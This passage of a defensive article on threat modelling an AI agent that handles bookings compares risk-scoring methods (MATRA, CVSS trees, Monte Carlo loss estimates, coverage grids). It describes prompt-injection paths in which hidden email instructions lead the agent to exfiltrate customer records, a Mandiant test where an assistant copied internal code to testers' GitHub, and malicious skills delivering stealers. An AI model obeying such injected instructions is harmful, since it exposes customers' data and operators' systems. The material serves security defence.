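| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matches to ATT&CK | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Countermeasures | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
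| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Time per application | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

ThreatForest's clearest advantage is the number of steps, but more steps are useful only if they are correct and relevant. Someone has to review them, and for a solo developer, checking 240 steps would cost far more than the $6 difference in price. A single conversation looks like the better starting point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, so newer models may produce better trees with either approach.

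The scores measure how good the trees looked to AI raters. A second AI judge from a different model family generally gave similar scores, but it could miss the same problems. Human experts were to review the ratings, but the published scores don't depend on that review. Leo and colleagues did not compare the trees with ones experts had drawn independently, so we can't tell how many real attack paths were missing. They also didn't measure how often the system invented threats or steps.

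Attack trees scored lowest for a travel-booking service (0.56) and an AI chatbot (0.59), the two applications most like the booking platform. With only seven applications, this may be chance. The chatbot also had nine trees for its 12 threats, so some threats had no tree of their own.

ThreatForest analyses each threat separately, which is quicker but means it can model a shared weakness twice without linking the two instances. On the booking platform, it might draw one tree for stolen records and another for phishing, and a person would have to notice that both begin with the same support email.

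ThreatForest reads an application's code, but the booking developer's agent, OpenClaw, runs separately on the developer's workstation. Unless the developer mentioned the agent during the follow-up questions, ThreatForest could produce hundreds of steps without including it. The developer should give the data flow diagram and both lists to any model that drafts the trees, then check each path against the actual settings, such as whether the sandbox is on and who can message the agent on Telegram.

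## Scoring the connected paths

An attack tree can show that a support email leads to stolen customer records, but not whether the developer should deal with that path before one that takes the platform offline. MATRA ranks the scenarios by giving each a likelihood and combining it with the impact grade the owner has already chosen. Van hamme and colleagues call this semi-quantitative because experts choose the ratings and fixed tables turn them into a score from 1 to 9.

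### How MATRA calculates a score

The calculation begins with the attack vectors at the ends of the branches. For each vector, the analyst determines the capability fit by comparing the attacker's capability with the skill the vector requires.

| Attacker's capability | Vector needs low skill | Vector needs moderate skill | Vector needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
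| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

The analyst then estimates the residual success likelihood, the chance that the vector works despite existing controls. If no control affects the vector, this rating is High. The analyst uses another table to combine this rating with the capability fit and get the vector's likelihood.

| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
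|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Each objective takes the likelihood of its most likely vector, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. The scenario then takes the likelihood of its least likely objective, because the attacker must achieve them all. For example, if redirecting the agent has a High likelihood and getting the data out has a Low likelihood, the scenario's likelihood is Low.

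To get the risk, the analyst multiplies likelihood by impact, counting Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 (Very Low) | 2 (Low) | 3 (Moderate) |
| Moderate | 2 (Low) | 4 (Moderate) | 6 (High) |
| High | 3 (Moderate) | 6 (High) | 9 (Very High) |

For an accident, the analyst replaces the capability fit with an inherent likelihood, such as the chance that Claude writes a wrong database command during ordinary work.

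A High-impact scenario can't score below 3, however good the controls are. Eight of the booking platform's nine scenarios have High impact, so they can score only 3, 6 or 9. These scores rank the scenarios but don't measure how much their risks differ, so a 9 doesn't mean three times the risk of a 3.

### Three scenarios before and after controls

Van hamme and colleagues score three of the nine scenarios. In the theft of customer records, the malicious customer has low capability, but hiding instructions in an email attachment takes little skill and no control reliably stops it, so they rate redirecting the agent High. They also rate getting the data out High, because no control limits the shell tool, email or Telegram images. A Telegram link gets a lower residual rating because it requires a click, but the attacker can use the easier routes instead. The scenario scores 9.

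Turning on the sandbox without network access leaves the risk score at 9, because the email and Telegram vectors bypass it. Van hamme and colleagues rate every way of getting the data out as Low once the developer adds an allow-list for outgoing email and a filter for URLs in the agent's replies. The score then falls to 3, even though redirecting the agent is still rated High.

In the database outage, a competitor with moderate capability uses a web page to make the agent overload the database. Both objectives are High, so this scenario also scores 9. Van hamme and colleagues reduce the score to 3 with a query time limit, a limit on simultaneous connections, and a check that rejects any query PostgreSQL estimates will be too expensive. The developer should enforce these controls outside the agent's control, because a PostgreSQL user can normally turn off the time limit for its own session.

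Mistakenly cancelling paid bookings scores 6. Claude has a Moderate inherent likelihood of writing a wrong command, and the command has a High likelihood of changing data because nothing restricts it. A read-only database account makes the change unlikely, which lowers the score to 3.

| Scenario and threat source | Controls | Redirection or model error | Second objective | Published risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
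| Stolen records, malicious customer | None | High | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox | High | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox, email allow-list and URL filter | High | Low | 3 |
| Database outage, competitor | None | High | High | 9 |
| | Query controls | High | Low | 3 |
| Corrupted bookings, accident | None | Moderate | High | 6 |
| | Read-only account | Moderate | Low | 3 |

### Checking the published scores

The accident's score of 6 uses the High impact grade that the scenario inherited from deliberate attacks. If it used the Moderate grade that the impact matrix gives accidental corruption, the risk would be 4 before the control and 2 after it. A developer who has decided to act on every risk labelled High would then no longer have the accident on their list, because a score of 4 is Moderate.

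The three reductions to 3 are also doubtful. In the combination table, a vector with High capability fit and Low residual likelihood still has a Moderate likelihood, which gives 6 when combined with High impact.

For the stolen records, the customer has low capability, so the fit is High for any vector that needs only low skill. The risk can fall to 3 only if every vector for getting the data out needs at least moderate skill, which is hard to reconcile with Van hamme and colleagues' view that the customer needs almost no technical skill. If any of these vectors needs only low skill, the correct score is 6. It could stay at 9 if the email allow-list includes the malicious customer.

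The outage's score is even harder to reduce. The competitor has moderate capability, so the fit is High for vectors that need low or moderate skill. The table would give a 3 only if every way of overloading the database needed high skill, but a beginner could write a query that overloads it by pairing every booking with every other booking.

Van hamme and colleagues score the accident by a different rule. Their general instructions would combine its ratings using the same table, in which a Moderate inherent likelihood and a High residual likelihood give High. In the worked case, they instead cap the result at the inherent likelihood, so the likelihood of a wrong command stays Moderate.

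| Scenario | Published risk before and after controls | Risk using the combination table throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen records | 9, then 3 | 9, then 6 if any way of getting the data out needs only low skill |
| Database outage | 9, then 3 | 9, then 6 unless every way of overloading the database needs high skill |
| Corrupted bookings | 6, then 3 | 9, then 6; or 6, then 4 with Moderate impact |

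All three published results would make sense if each vector took the lower of its two ratings and the attackers were fully capable of using the vectors. Taking the lower rating suits controls that work the same way against everyone. For example, a read-only account blocks a wrong command however skilled its author is, provided the agent can't find another password. The combination table suits controls that a skilled attacker might get around, such as a filter for suspicious text. The developer could use either rule, but should write down which one applies to each control before comparing scores.

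### Testing the maximum and minimum rules

Some simple probabilities show how far MATRA's rules for combining ratings can misstate the risk.

Suppose an attacker has three independent vectors for redirecting the agent, each with a 0.4 chance of success. The chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, so the chance that at least one works is about 0.78. Using only the highest single-vector probability gives 0.4.

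Taking the lowest objective has the opposite effect. If an attack needs two independent steps and each has a 0.5 chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 0.25, but the minimum rule gives 0.5.

These errors can change a grade. *strideSEA* (2025), a method for evaluating security with STRIDE and attack trees, converts Low, Moderate and High likelihoods into probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and suggests that Low should mean something like less than 0.3. On that scale, the probability that at least one of three independent Moderate vectors succeeds is about 0.88, which is almost High. The probability that two independent Moderate steps both succeed is 0.25, which is Low. MATRA would rate both cases Moderate.

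The two errors sometimes cancel out. If the attacker has the three vectors above for one objective and a single vector with a 0.5 chance for the other, the true probability is 0.78 × 0.5, or about 0.39. MATRA's rules give 0.4, which is close only by luck. With one vector for each objective, only the overstatement remains.

Independence is often a poor assumption for an AI agent. Attacks that hide text in an email, a web page or a file all depend on Claude obeying instructions it should ignore. If a new version of Claude becomes better at ignoring them, all three vectors become less likely to work. In the extreme case, they all succeed or all fail, and the maximum rule is exactly right.

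| Case | Independent | Succeed or fail together | MATRA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three alternative vectors, each 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two required steps, each 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Required steps can be linked too. A model that has obeyed a hidden instruction to read the customer records will probably obey a following instruction to send them. If redirection succeeds half the time and sending then works nine times out of ten, the probability that both succeed is 0.45, much closer to the minimum rule's 0.5 than to 0.25. A control that doesn't depend on the model, such as a block on outgoing network traffic, makes the steps more independent and gives the developer more protection than the minimum rule shows.

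The maximum rule can only understate the likelihood of an objective, because the chance that at least one vector works is never lower than the chance that the best vector works. If the objectives' likelihoods are right, the minimum rule can only overstate the likelihood of the scenario, because the chance that every step works is never higher than the chance that the hardest step works. Both limits hold however the vectors or steps depend on one another.

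MATRA's likelihood ratings also don't cover a stated period, which makes repeated attempts hard to score. A hidden instruction that works one time in 20 is unlikely to succeed in a single email, but if a customer sends 20 such emails and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 64 percent. The developer should decide whether a rating means "per email" or "within a year" and use the same meaning throughout.

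To offset some of these weaknesses, Van hamme and colleagues recommend considering the full attack surface (all feasible vectors) as well as the easiest path. They give no formula for doing this, but the developer could record how many combinations of vectors remain. For example, the sandbox leaves the score for stolen records at 9 but cuts the combinations from 20 to 15.

### Simulating losses in money

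ThreatFinderAI, the free tool with the catalogue of AI threats, uses amounts of money instead of grades. An expert estimates the smallest and largest loss from one event, the fewest and most events in a given period, and how confident they are in each range. Von der Assen and colleagues use these estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values and records the spread of results.

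The tool draws losses from a log-normal distribution, whose long upper tail allows for occasional very large losses. It draws the number of events from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. After 100,000 runs, it reports the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the results as the optimistic, expected and pessimistic losses. A chart also shows the chance that losses will exceed any given amount.

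The legal advice company in the case study was considering using a language model to draft objection letters. It planned to remove personal details from prompts and have staff review the letters, but two risks remained. If the removal failed, the company could be fined and lose customers. If a letter contained copyrighted text from the commercial service that supplied the case files, that could lead to a legal dispute. The experts were 90 percent confident in their ranges for fines and lost customers, and 95 percent confident in those for a dispute.

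| Impact | Events in ten years | Loss per event (CHF) | Optimistic result | Expected result | Pessimistic result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Lost customers | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

The results look too high. The experts expected at most two fines of 100,000 francs, or 200,000 in total, but the pessimistic result is 233,629. The pessimistic results also exceed the corresponding limits of 2.5 million for lost customers and 300,000 for a dispute. A few runs should exceed the limits, because the experts were not certain of their ranges and neither distribution has an upper bound. But a fifth of the runs exceed even the pessimistic result, which is far too many for ranges in which the experts had at least 90 percent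 confidence.

The middle of the range has the same problem. For lost customers, the midpoints are 2.5 events and 300,000 francs. Multiplying them gives 750,000 francs, less than half the expected result of about 1.8 million. Von der Assen and colleagues also describe the results as annualised, although the estimates cover ten years. If the results are yearly, the gap is about ten times wider. The researchers don't explain the difference, so a company should do this multiplication before using the tool's figures to set a budget or buy insurance.

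The seven-digit results also suggest more precision than the round estimates can support. Running the simulation 100,000 times reduces random variation but can't correct a bad guess about how many customers would leave. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such estimates correct because there is so little data on AI risks.

Even so, the inputs could help the booking developer separate scenarios that all have High impact. An outage might cost between $500 and $5,000, while a leak of customer records might cost between $5,000 and $200,000. Writing down those ranges shows which loss could close the business, even without a simulation. The simulation doesn't use an attack tree, so to see how much a URL filter would help, the developer would have to guess the new number of leaks and rerun it.

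### Scoring attack-defence trees with CVSS

An attack-defence tree is an attack tree in which each control is attached to the steps it makes harder. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) score such trees with version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Their example is a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and uses outside services such as translators.

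The threat model has a tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to them. Each attack starts with preconditions that give the attacker a foothold and ends with an execution step. For example, an attacker might take over a clinician's computer and then use it to give the model harmful instructions.

For every step, the analyst finds a similar flaw in a public vulnerability database and copies four of its CVSS ratings. These cover how close the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a legitimate user must do something (UI). Each rating has a standard numerical value, and the formula for exploitability, or how easy the step is, multiplies them:

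E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

A simple attack over the internet that needs no privileges or user action scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible value.

Nagaraja and Bahsi combine steps much as MATRA does. They use the highest exploitability score among alternative steps and the lowest among steps that must all succeed. They add the impact score once, at the attacker's goal. A high impact on only one of confidentiality, integrity or availability adds 3.60, so the easiest path, with an exploitability score of 3.89, totals 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

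In the prompt-injection path to interfering with medical procedures, the attacker has five possible footholds:

| Foothold | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Taking over a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Taking over a user's account | 2.84 |
| Being a malicious user | 2.84 |
| Intercepting web traffic | 2.22 |
| Stealing an API key | 2.07 |

The easiest foothold and the injection itself each have an exploitability of 3.89, so the path scores 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi then compare four sets of controls. They model each control as a change to one or more ratings. Stronger login checks, for example, raise the privileges an attacker needs, and human approval adds a required user action. They also rate each control's cost from 1 to 4, covering engineering, infrastructure, operations and inconvenience to users.

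| Defences | Easiest foothold | Injection step | Whole path | Final score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie sessions to approved devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up inputs and separate instructions from data | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five footholds and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

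Protecting one foothold does little because the attacker can use another. Cleaning up inputs and separating instructions from data lowers the score to 5.9 without changing the login system, so it suits a team that can't change its infrastructure. In a second example, where the attacker tampers with the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks, controls on the execution step alone reduce the score from 7.5 to 5.3. Adding protection for the footholds doesn't reduce it further.

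Nagaraja and Bahsi treat this levelling-off as a useful warning against redundant protection, but it is partly a product of the minimum rule. Suppose protected footholds leave the attacker with a 0.4 chance of getting in and a 0.6 chance of injecting harmful instructions after that. The attack then has a 0.24 chance of success. If human approval lowers the second figure to 0.4, the chance of success falls by a third, to 0.16. The minimum is 0.4 in both cases, so a team that relied on it would see no benefit from the approval step. Nagaraja and Bahsi do recommend human approval as an additional safeguard for high-impact medical actions, but their score can't show how much it helps.

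Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule for linking the steps has another weakness. If most footholds involve complex attacks, the rule treats the execution step as complex too. This is why the injection step falls from 3.89 to 2.22 when the defences protect only the footholds. But an attacker who uses a simpler foothold doesn't face the difficulties of the others. The rule also treats execution as complex when there are equal numbers of simple and complex footholds, a choice Nagaraja and Bahsi call conservative although it lowers the estimated risk.

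Before any defences are added, 13 of the 15 attack branches across the three goals score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their focus on serious harms and easily reached systems, and advise using the scores to compare defences instead of treating equal scores as equal risks. The scores have two digits, but each comes from choosing among a few fixed ratings. Changing attack complexity from low to high cuts a step's exploitability score by 43 percent, whether the defence makes the attack slightly harder or almost impossible. They didn't run attacks against the defences to check how much harder they made them.

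Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) separated the risks better with a simpler scale. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, they divided interference with medical procedures into four outcomes and rated the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5. They based likelihood on the most feasible attack path.

| Outcome | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
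| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information mixed with another's | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The CVSS version gives four of the five attack branches for this goal the same score. The simpler version distinguishes between outcomes because its impact scale describes harm to patients, from none to life-threatening, while the CVSS version records only a high impact on integrity. The ratings are still expert judgements, and Nagaraja and Bahsi had not yet checked them with healthcare and security professionals.

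CVSS also fits some of the booking platform's risks badly. It rates attacks, so it has no natural way to score Claude's mistaken cancellation of paid bookings. Nagaraja and Bahsi say that version 3.1 can't directly represent runaway costs or agents stuck in loops either. They leave logging and alerts out of the exploitability score because these controls limit damage without making a successful attack harder. A hospital that already tracks software flaws with CVSS may find the framework convenient, but a solo developer would spend a long time looking for comparable flaws and gain little over MATRA's three grades.

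### Finding better evidence for the ratings

All three approaches would be more reliable with data on how often attacks succeed. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018) uses historical data to fill in values on an attack tree for cash-machine fraud. The case study leaves out attacks that use malware or brute force because less data was available on them, even though cash machines have been targets for much longer than AI agents.

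For agents, MITRE uses the maturity of an attack technique as a rough guide to its real-world likelihood. A technique that criminals already use deserves a higher rating than one that researchers have only described. Maturity doesn't show whether the technique would work against a particular installation, so the developer still has to test that.

Van hamme and colleagues suggest improving their ratings with results from simulated attacks and operational logs. The booking developer could send 50 test emails with varied hidden instructions to a copy of the agent that holds invented customer records, and count how often it follows them. If it never does, the true success rate for similar emails could still be as high as about 6 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. An attacker who keeps adjusting the wording may succeed more often. The developer should repeat the test whenever Anthropic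 changes the model, because the old result may no longer apply.

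## Checking that both lists are covered

Only paths that somebody has drawn get a risk score. If the developer never draws a path from the email plugin's code to the customer database, the final ranking looks the same as if that path were impossible.

To find such gaps, the developer can ask four questions:

1. Does every entry point lead to at least one harm, or is there a written reason why it leads to none?
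2. Does every harm have at least one path to it, or a written reason why it has none?
3. Has somebody decided whether each entry point could lead to each harm?
4. Are the two lists complete?

The developer can answer the first three questions by counting, but not the fourth, because nobody knows how many entry points or harms are missing.

### A grid of entry points and harms

A coverage grid is a table with one row for each entry point and one column for each impact scenario. In each cell, the developer writes a path, gives a reason for excluding one, or marks the cell as open if undecided. Seven entry points and nine scenarios make 63 cells. The grid was devised for this example and isn't part of MATRA or another published method. Nobody has tested whether it helps teams find more threats.

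The most similar published work is a classification by Baek and colleagues, who label each study of attacks on agents with the boundaries the attacks cross, the parts of the system affected, the security properties violated and the types of agent tested. They warn that a study with several labels did not necessarily test every combination of them. A threat model can likewise include every entry point and every impact without covering every combination, so the developer should measure coverage of rows, columns and cells separately.

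| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Entry-point coverage | Rows with at least one path, or with a reasoned exclusion in every cell, divided by all rows |
| Harm coverage | Columns with at least one path, or with a reasoned exclusion in every cell, divided by all columns |
| Pair coverage | Cells with a path or a reasoned exclusion, divided by all cells |

The first two measures can both reach 100 percent while most of the grid is empty. In the booking grid, nine well-placed paths are enough to put one in every row and every column, but 54 of the 63 cells would still be empty and pair coverage would be only 14 percent. Pair coverage of 100 percent guarantees 100 percent on the other two measures, but they are still useful early on, when an empty row is the most urgent thing to fix.

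Accidents, such as the mistaken cancellation of paid bookings, don't come through an entry point, so they need an extra row. This row adds nine cells, which the developer should count separately from the 63.

Part of the grid might look like this:

| | Planted memory (4) | Stolen records (6) | Corrupted bookings (8) | Phishing messages (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support email | Path: the agent saves an instruction from an email as a note | Path: hidden instructions make the agent query the records and send them out | Path: hidden instructions make the agent change bookings | Path: hidden instructions make the agent write to customers |
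| Memory | Excluded: same event as the harm; recorded under the channel the text came from | Path: an old note makes the agent put records in an image address | Path: an old note changes how the agent handles a later booking job | Path: an old note makes the agent add a fraudulent link to its replies |
| Extension code | Path: the code writes to memory directly | Path: the code finds the database password and copies the records | Path: the code uses the same password to change bookings | Path: the email plugin sends messages in the developer's name |
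| Model provider | Open | Path: an intruder reads the records that the agent sends to Claude | Open | Open |

These 16 cells contain 12 paths, one exclusion and three open questions. Every row and column has a path, but pair coverage is 13 out of 16, or 81 percent.

The earlier attack tree for stolen records requires the attacker to redirect the agent, so it can't include the path through the model provider. An intruder in Anthropic's systems might read customers' records in the query results sent to Claude without giving the agent any instructions. This path therefore needs its own branch. If the developer decides that Anthropic's security makes such a theft unlikely, the path gets a lower score but stays in the grid.

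Most cells contain paths because one agent reads all the incoming text and has all the tools. If the developer used a separate agent for support email, without access to the production database or the workspace folder, they could justify excluding more cells.

### What counts as a reason for excluding a path

An exclusion should mean that no route exists. "Unlikely" is a likelihood rating, so it belongs in the scoring step. If a control blocks a route, the developer should keep the route in the cell and name the control beside it, because someone could disable or bypass the control.

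A Mandiant test described by Help Net Security shows how an exclusion based on a control can go wrong. The target was an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code repositories. The testers convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. GitHub was an approved domain, so the assistant copied sensitive internal code to the testers' repository. A team that had written "excluded: the assistant can only contact approved domains" would have wrongly marked this cell as decided.

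Each exclusion should also include the fact it depends on, such as "the support agent has no database password", so that someone else can check it.

### Harms missing from the booking example

A harm that has no column won't appear in the grid, so the developer should first compare the nine scenarios with the impact matrix they came from. The matrix has 21 combinations of an asset and a property. Van hamme and colleagues rate 12, and their scenarios cover ten of those 12, or 83 percent. The two left out are the integrity of workspace files, which they rate High for an attack, and the availability of the agent, which they rate Moderate. MATRA calls for scenarios that are distinct and possible in the system's architecture, and both seem to qualify.

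The integrity of workspace files is the more serious omission. The workspace folder holds the product's source code and deployment scripts, and the agent can edit both. Hidden instructions in a support email could make it add a few lines to a script that the developer deploys the following week. The altered code could affect every business that uses the booking platform, and it would keep running even if the developer uninstalled the agent. The controls proposed for stolen records and corrupted bookings (an email allow-list, a URL filter and a read-only database account) wouldn't help much, because the agent could still edit files. The developer should add a tenth scenario, "altered code reaches the live platform", and review the agent's changes before deploying them.

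The agent's availability matters less when the business owner can answer support email by hand for a few days. It would matter more if customers depended on the agent, as they might have at the financial-services company with the runaway accounting agent. The developer could add an eleventh scenario for unanswered support requests, or write down why the loss of availability is acceptable. With both new scenarios, the grid would have 77 cells.

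Van hamme and colleagues mark the other nine combinations in the matrix as not applicable instead of rating them, and each of these needs a reason too. One of the nine is the availability of workspace files, but MITRE found that OpenClaw requires no approval for destructive commands such as `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. If the developer has no other copy of the source code, that command could end work on the product.

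### The missing path through extension code

As forward tracing showed, the published attack trees have no branch for an extension whose own code steals the data, and the four threat sources don't include a supplier who might write one. This omission fits MATRA's purpose of working out how known threats to language models affect a particular system. Malicious software is older than those threats but can cause the same harms.

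Malicious skills were also a current problem for OpenClaw's users. On February 2, 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal published *From Automation to Infection*, which reported hundreds of malicious skills among the more than 3,016 it had analysed. Van hamme and colleagues were still consulting sources for their case in mid-March.

One of these skills claimed to provide data from Yahoo Finance. No antivirus engine flagged it, because the package contained almost no code. Its instructions told users they first had to download and run another program, and VirusTotal describes this workflow as the malware itself. On Windows, the program was a file that several security companies identified as a trojan. On a Mac, a disguised script installed a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

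Other counts from the same period vary. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an audit by Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12 percent. Of the 341, 335 used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender found that about 17 percent of the skills it had analysed were malicious.

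The counts show that criminals were using this entry point, though there were far fewer attackers than skills, since a single publisher was responsible for 314 of the skills that VirusTotal identified. None of the percentages is the probability that the booking developer's email plugin is malicious. A developer who chose an established plugin after reading its code would face a lower risk than someone who installed skills at random.

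After the marketplace began scanning skills, Unit 42 found five malicious ones that had got past the screening between February and May. Two of them delivered programs that steal information from Macs. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts responsible. Screening therefore makes this path less likely but doesn't justify excluding it.

The main branches for redirecting the agent start from four of the seven entry points: Telegram, support email, web pages and workspace files. Those branches alone cover 57 percent of the entry points. Tracing entry points forward adds memory and extension code, which raises coverage to 86 percent, and the path through Anthropic's systems covers the last one.

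The developer can see this gap only because the list of entry points came from the data flow diagram. A team that copied its rows from its attack trees would have no row for extension code, so its grid would show full coverage.

### Estimating what both lists leave out

Mbaka and Tuma (2024) point out in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* that threat analysis has no agreed "definition-of-done". A full grid shows that the developer has dealt with everything on the lists, but an eighth entry point that nobody thought of would not lower any of the three measures.

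Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then see how many animals in a second catch have marks. Two people can list entry points separately and use the same formula:

estimated total = (entries on first list × entries on second list) ÷ entries on both lists

Suppose each person lists seven entry points. If six are on both lists, the two people have found eight between them and the estimated total is 7 × 7 ÷ 6, or about 8.2. If only four are on both lists, they have found ten but the estimate is about 12, so they should keep looking.

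The formula assumes that the lists are independent and that every entry point is equally easy to notice, and neither is likely to be true. Two people who have read the same catalogue tend to overlook the same unfamiliar channels, which makes the estimate too low. A large overlap therefore doesn't prove that the lists are complete, though a small one is a useful warning that they aren't. A solo developer could get the second list from a colleague at another company, or from a language model that hasn't seen the first.

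A threat catalogue gives the developer an outside standard to check the grid against. If every item in the catalogue has a cell in the grid or a reason for leaving it out, the developer has considered the attacks the compilers knew about when they last updated it. When MITRE investigated OpenClaw in February 2026, it identified seven new techniques for its ATLAS catalogue. A developer who had accounted for every ATLAS entry in January would not have been prompted to consider those seven.

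### A completeness score of 0.93

*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, presents a general threat model for systems that use language models, with 24 types of threat drawn from 45 sources. Karagjaur reports a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1, based on a comparison between the threat model's seven system assets and Mistral Small 3.1, a language model that anyone can download.

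For each asset, Karagjaur looked for a matching component in Mistral's documentation and code. A full match scored 1, a partial match 0.5 and no match 0. Six assets scored 1: the model, its input interface, the processing system, the hardware, the supporting software and the supporting IT infrastructure. The training system scored 0.5 because Mistral documents how to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular use) but not how the company trained it originally. The calculation is:

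completeness = (6 × 1 + 0.5) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.93

This shows that nearly everything in the threat model exists in the real system, but not that the threat model covers the whole system, because the calculation divides by the threat model's own assets. A component that Karagjaur overlooked would not lower the score. Deleting the training system from the threat model would raise the score to a perfect 1 while making the analysis worse. Matches for hardware, software and infrastructure also count twice, because the list includes them both separately and as parts of the processing system.

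The booking example would score even higher by this standard. It would get a 1 because all seven of its assets exist in the deployment, even though it has no asset for the money a runaway agent could spend.

Karagjaur also concludes that threats to the training system don't apply to Mistral Small, because the match was only partial. This is a poor reason to exclude them. Mistral must have trained the model somehow, so without public documentation, a user should write down an assumption about the training rather than drop the threats. In the thesis, Karagjaur acknowledges that the same person designed and scored the threat model, and that a single language model may not represent others.

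A separate experiment in the thesis provides firmer evidence about one threat. Karagjaur sent Mistral Small 73 text prompts designed to make it break its safety rules. It produced harmful output for 57 of them (78 percent), and for 51 (70 percent) when Mistral's optional safety prompt was on. The result confirms that this threat belongs on the list, but it can't show which other threats are missing.

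### Whether a diagram helps people check threats

A team might try to confirm its list by going through the data flow diagram again. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, tested how much the diagram helps with one part of this, telling real threats from invented ones. They gave 98 students in two countries a list containing both and measured how well the students told them apart. Participants also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages.

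Adding a data flow diagram had no significant effect on the students' accuracy, although they considered it useful. In the slides *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (July 2025), Mbaka describes performance with and without the diagram as statistically equivalent. This is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference, which can mean that a study was too small. Mbaka also summarises a follow-up experiment with four groups, in which neither a data flow diagram nor advice from a language model improved validation, and having both was no better than having one.

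The students in these experiments removed false threats from an existing list. They didn't have to find missing ones, so the results don't show that a data flow diagram is useless for listing entry points. Mbaka also names the use of students as a limitation, and experienced analysts might get more from a diagram. A second look at the same diagram gives the booking developer only weak evidence that a path is real. Writing out the sequence of messages, from the customer's email to the database query and the reply, may be a better check because an attack path is itself a sequence.

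### Turning cells into tests

The strongest evidence for a path is an attack that works. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera describe a way to organise attack tests. Their basic unit is the threat snapshot, a test definition that specifies where the attack enters, what the attacker wants, where to look for the attack's effects, how to score them and what a successful attack would produce. Testers then add the attack text and run the test.

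A threat snapshot roughly corresponds to one cell of the coverage grid, because it connects one entry point to one attacker goal. If the goal is to steal records, the developer could specify a support email as the entry point and define success as an image address that contains an invented customer's details.

Ghosh and colleagues tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes a report. They created 22 snapshots, wrote or generated 21 attacks for each and ran every attack five times, 2,310 runs in total. They scored each run at three stages of the assistant's work. At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 snapshots. Some of those 19 snapshots had very low average scores, so a developer who tried each attack once could easily have concluded that those paths didn't work.

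Scoring several stages also showed where the assistant offered some protection. Attacks hidden in source material weakened as the assistant refined and finalised its report, with each step reducing the average risk score by about two thirds. Harmful requests from the user, however, became more effective along the way. A test of the final report alone would have missed both patterns.

To save time, the researchers inserted the hidden attacks into the search results, so their scores measure what happens after the assistant has retrieved a malicious page, not how often it would retrieve one. The researchers also relied heavily on a language model to judge success. In a sample of 99 outputs, the model gave exactly the same score as a person 76.8 percent of the time, so a person should read any result that would change a decision.

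Ghosh and colleagues track coverage by assigning snapshots to risk categories, which is less precise than deciding each cell. Their denial-of-service category, for example, depends on one snapshot, in which the attacker tries to make the assistant refuse its task. That snapshot provides no evidence about an agent that runs up a bill or overloads a database.

The research assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps, while OpenClaw chooses its own, so tests of the booking agent should run the whole job. *LivePI* (2026), a set of tests for OpenClaw, shows how to do this by pairing a planted message with an ordinary request. In its email test, the attacker's message is already in the inbox when the user asks the agent to "check the recent 5 emails and reply". Another test hides instructions in a to-do list that the user asks the agent to complete. The booking developer could use these patterns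 on the test copy of the agent to test the support email and workspace file rows.

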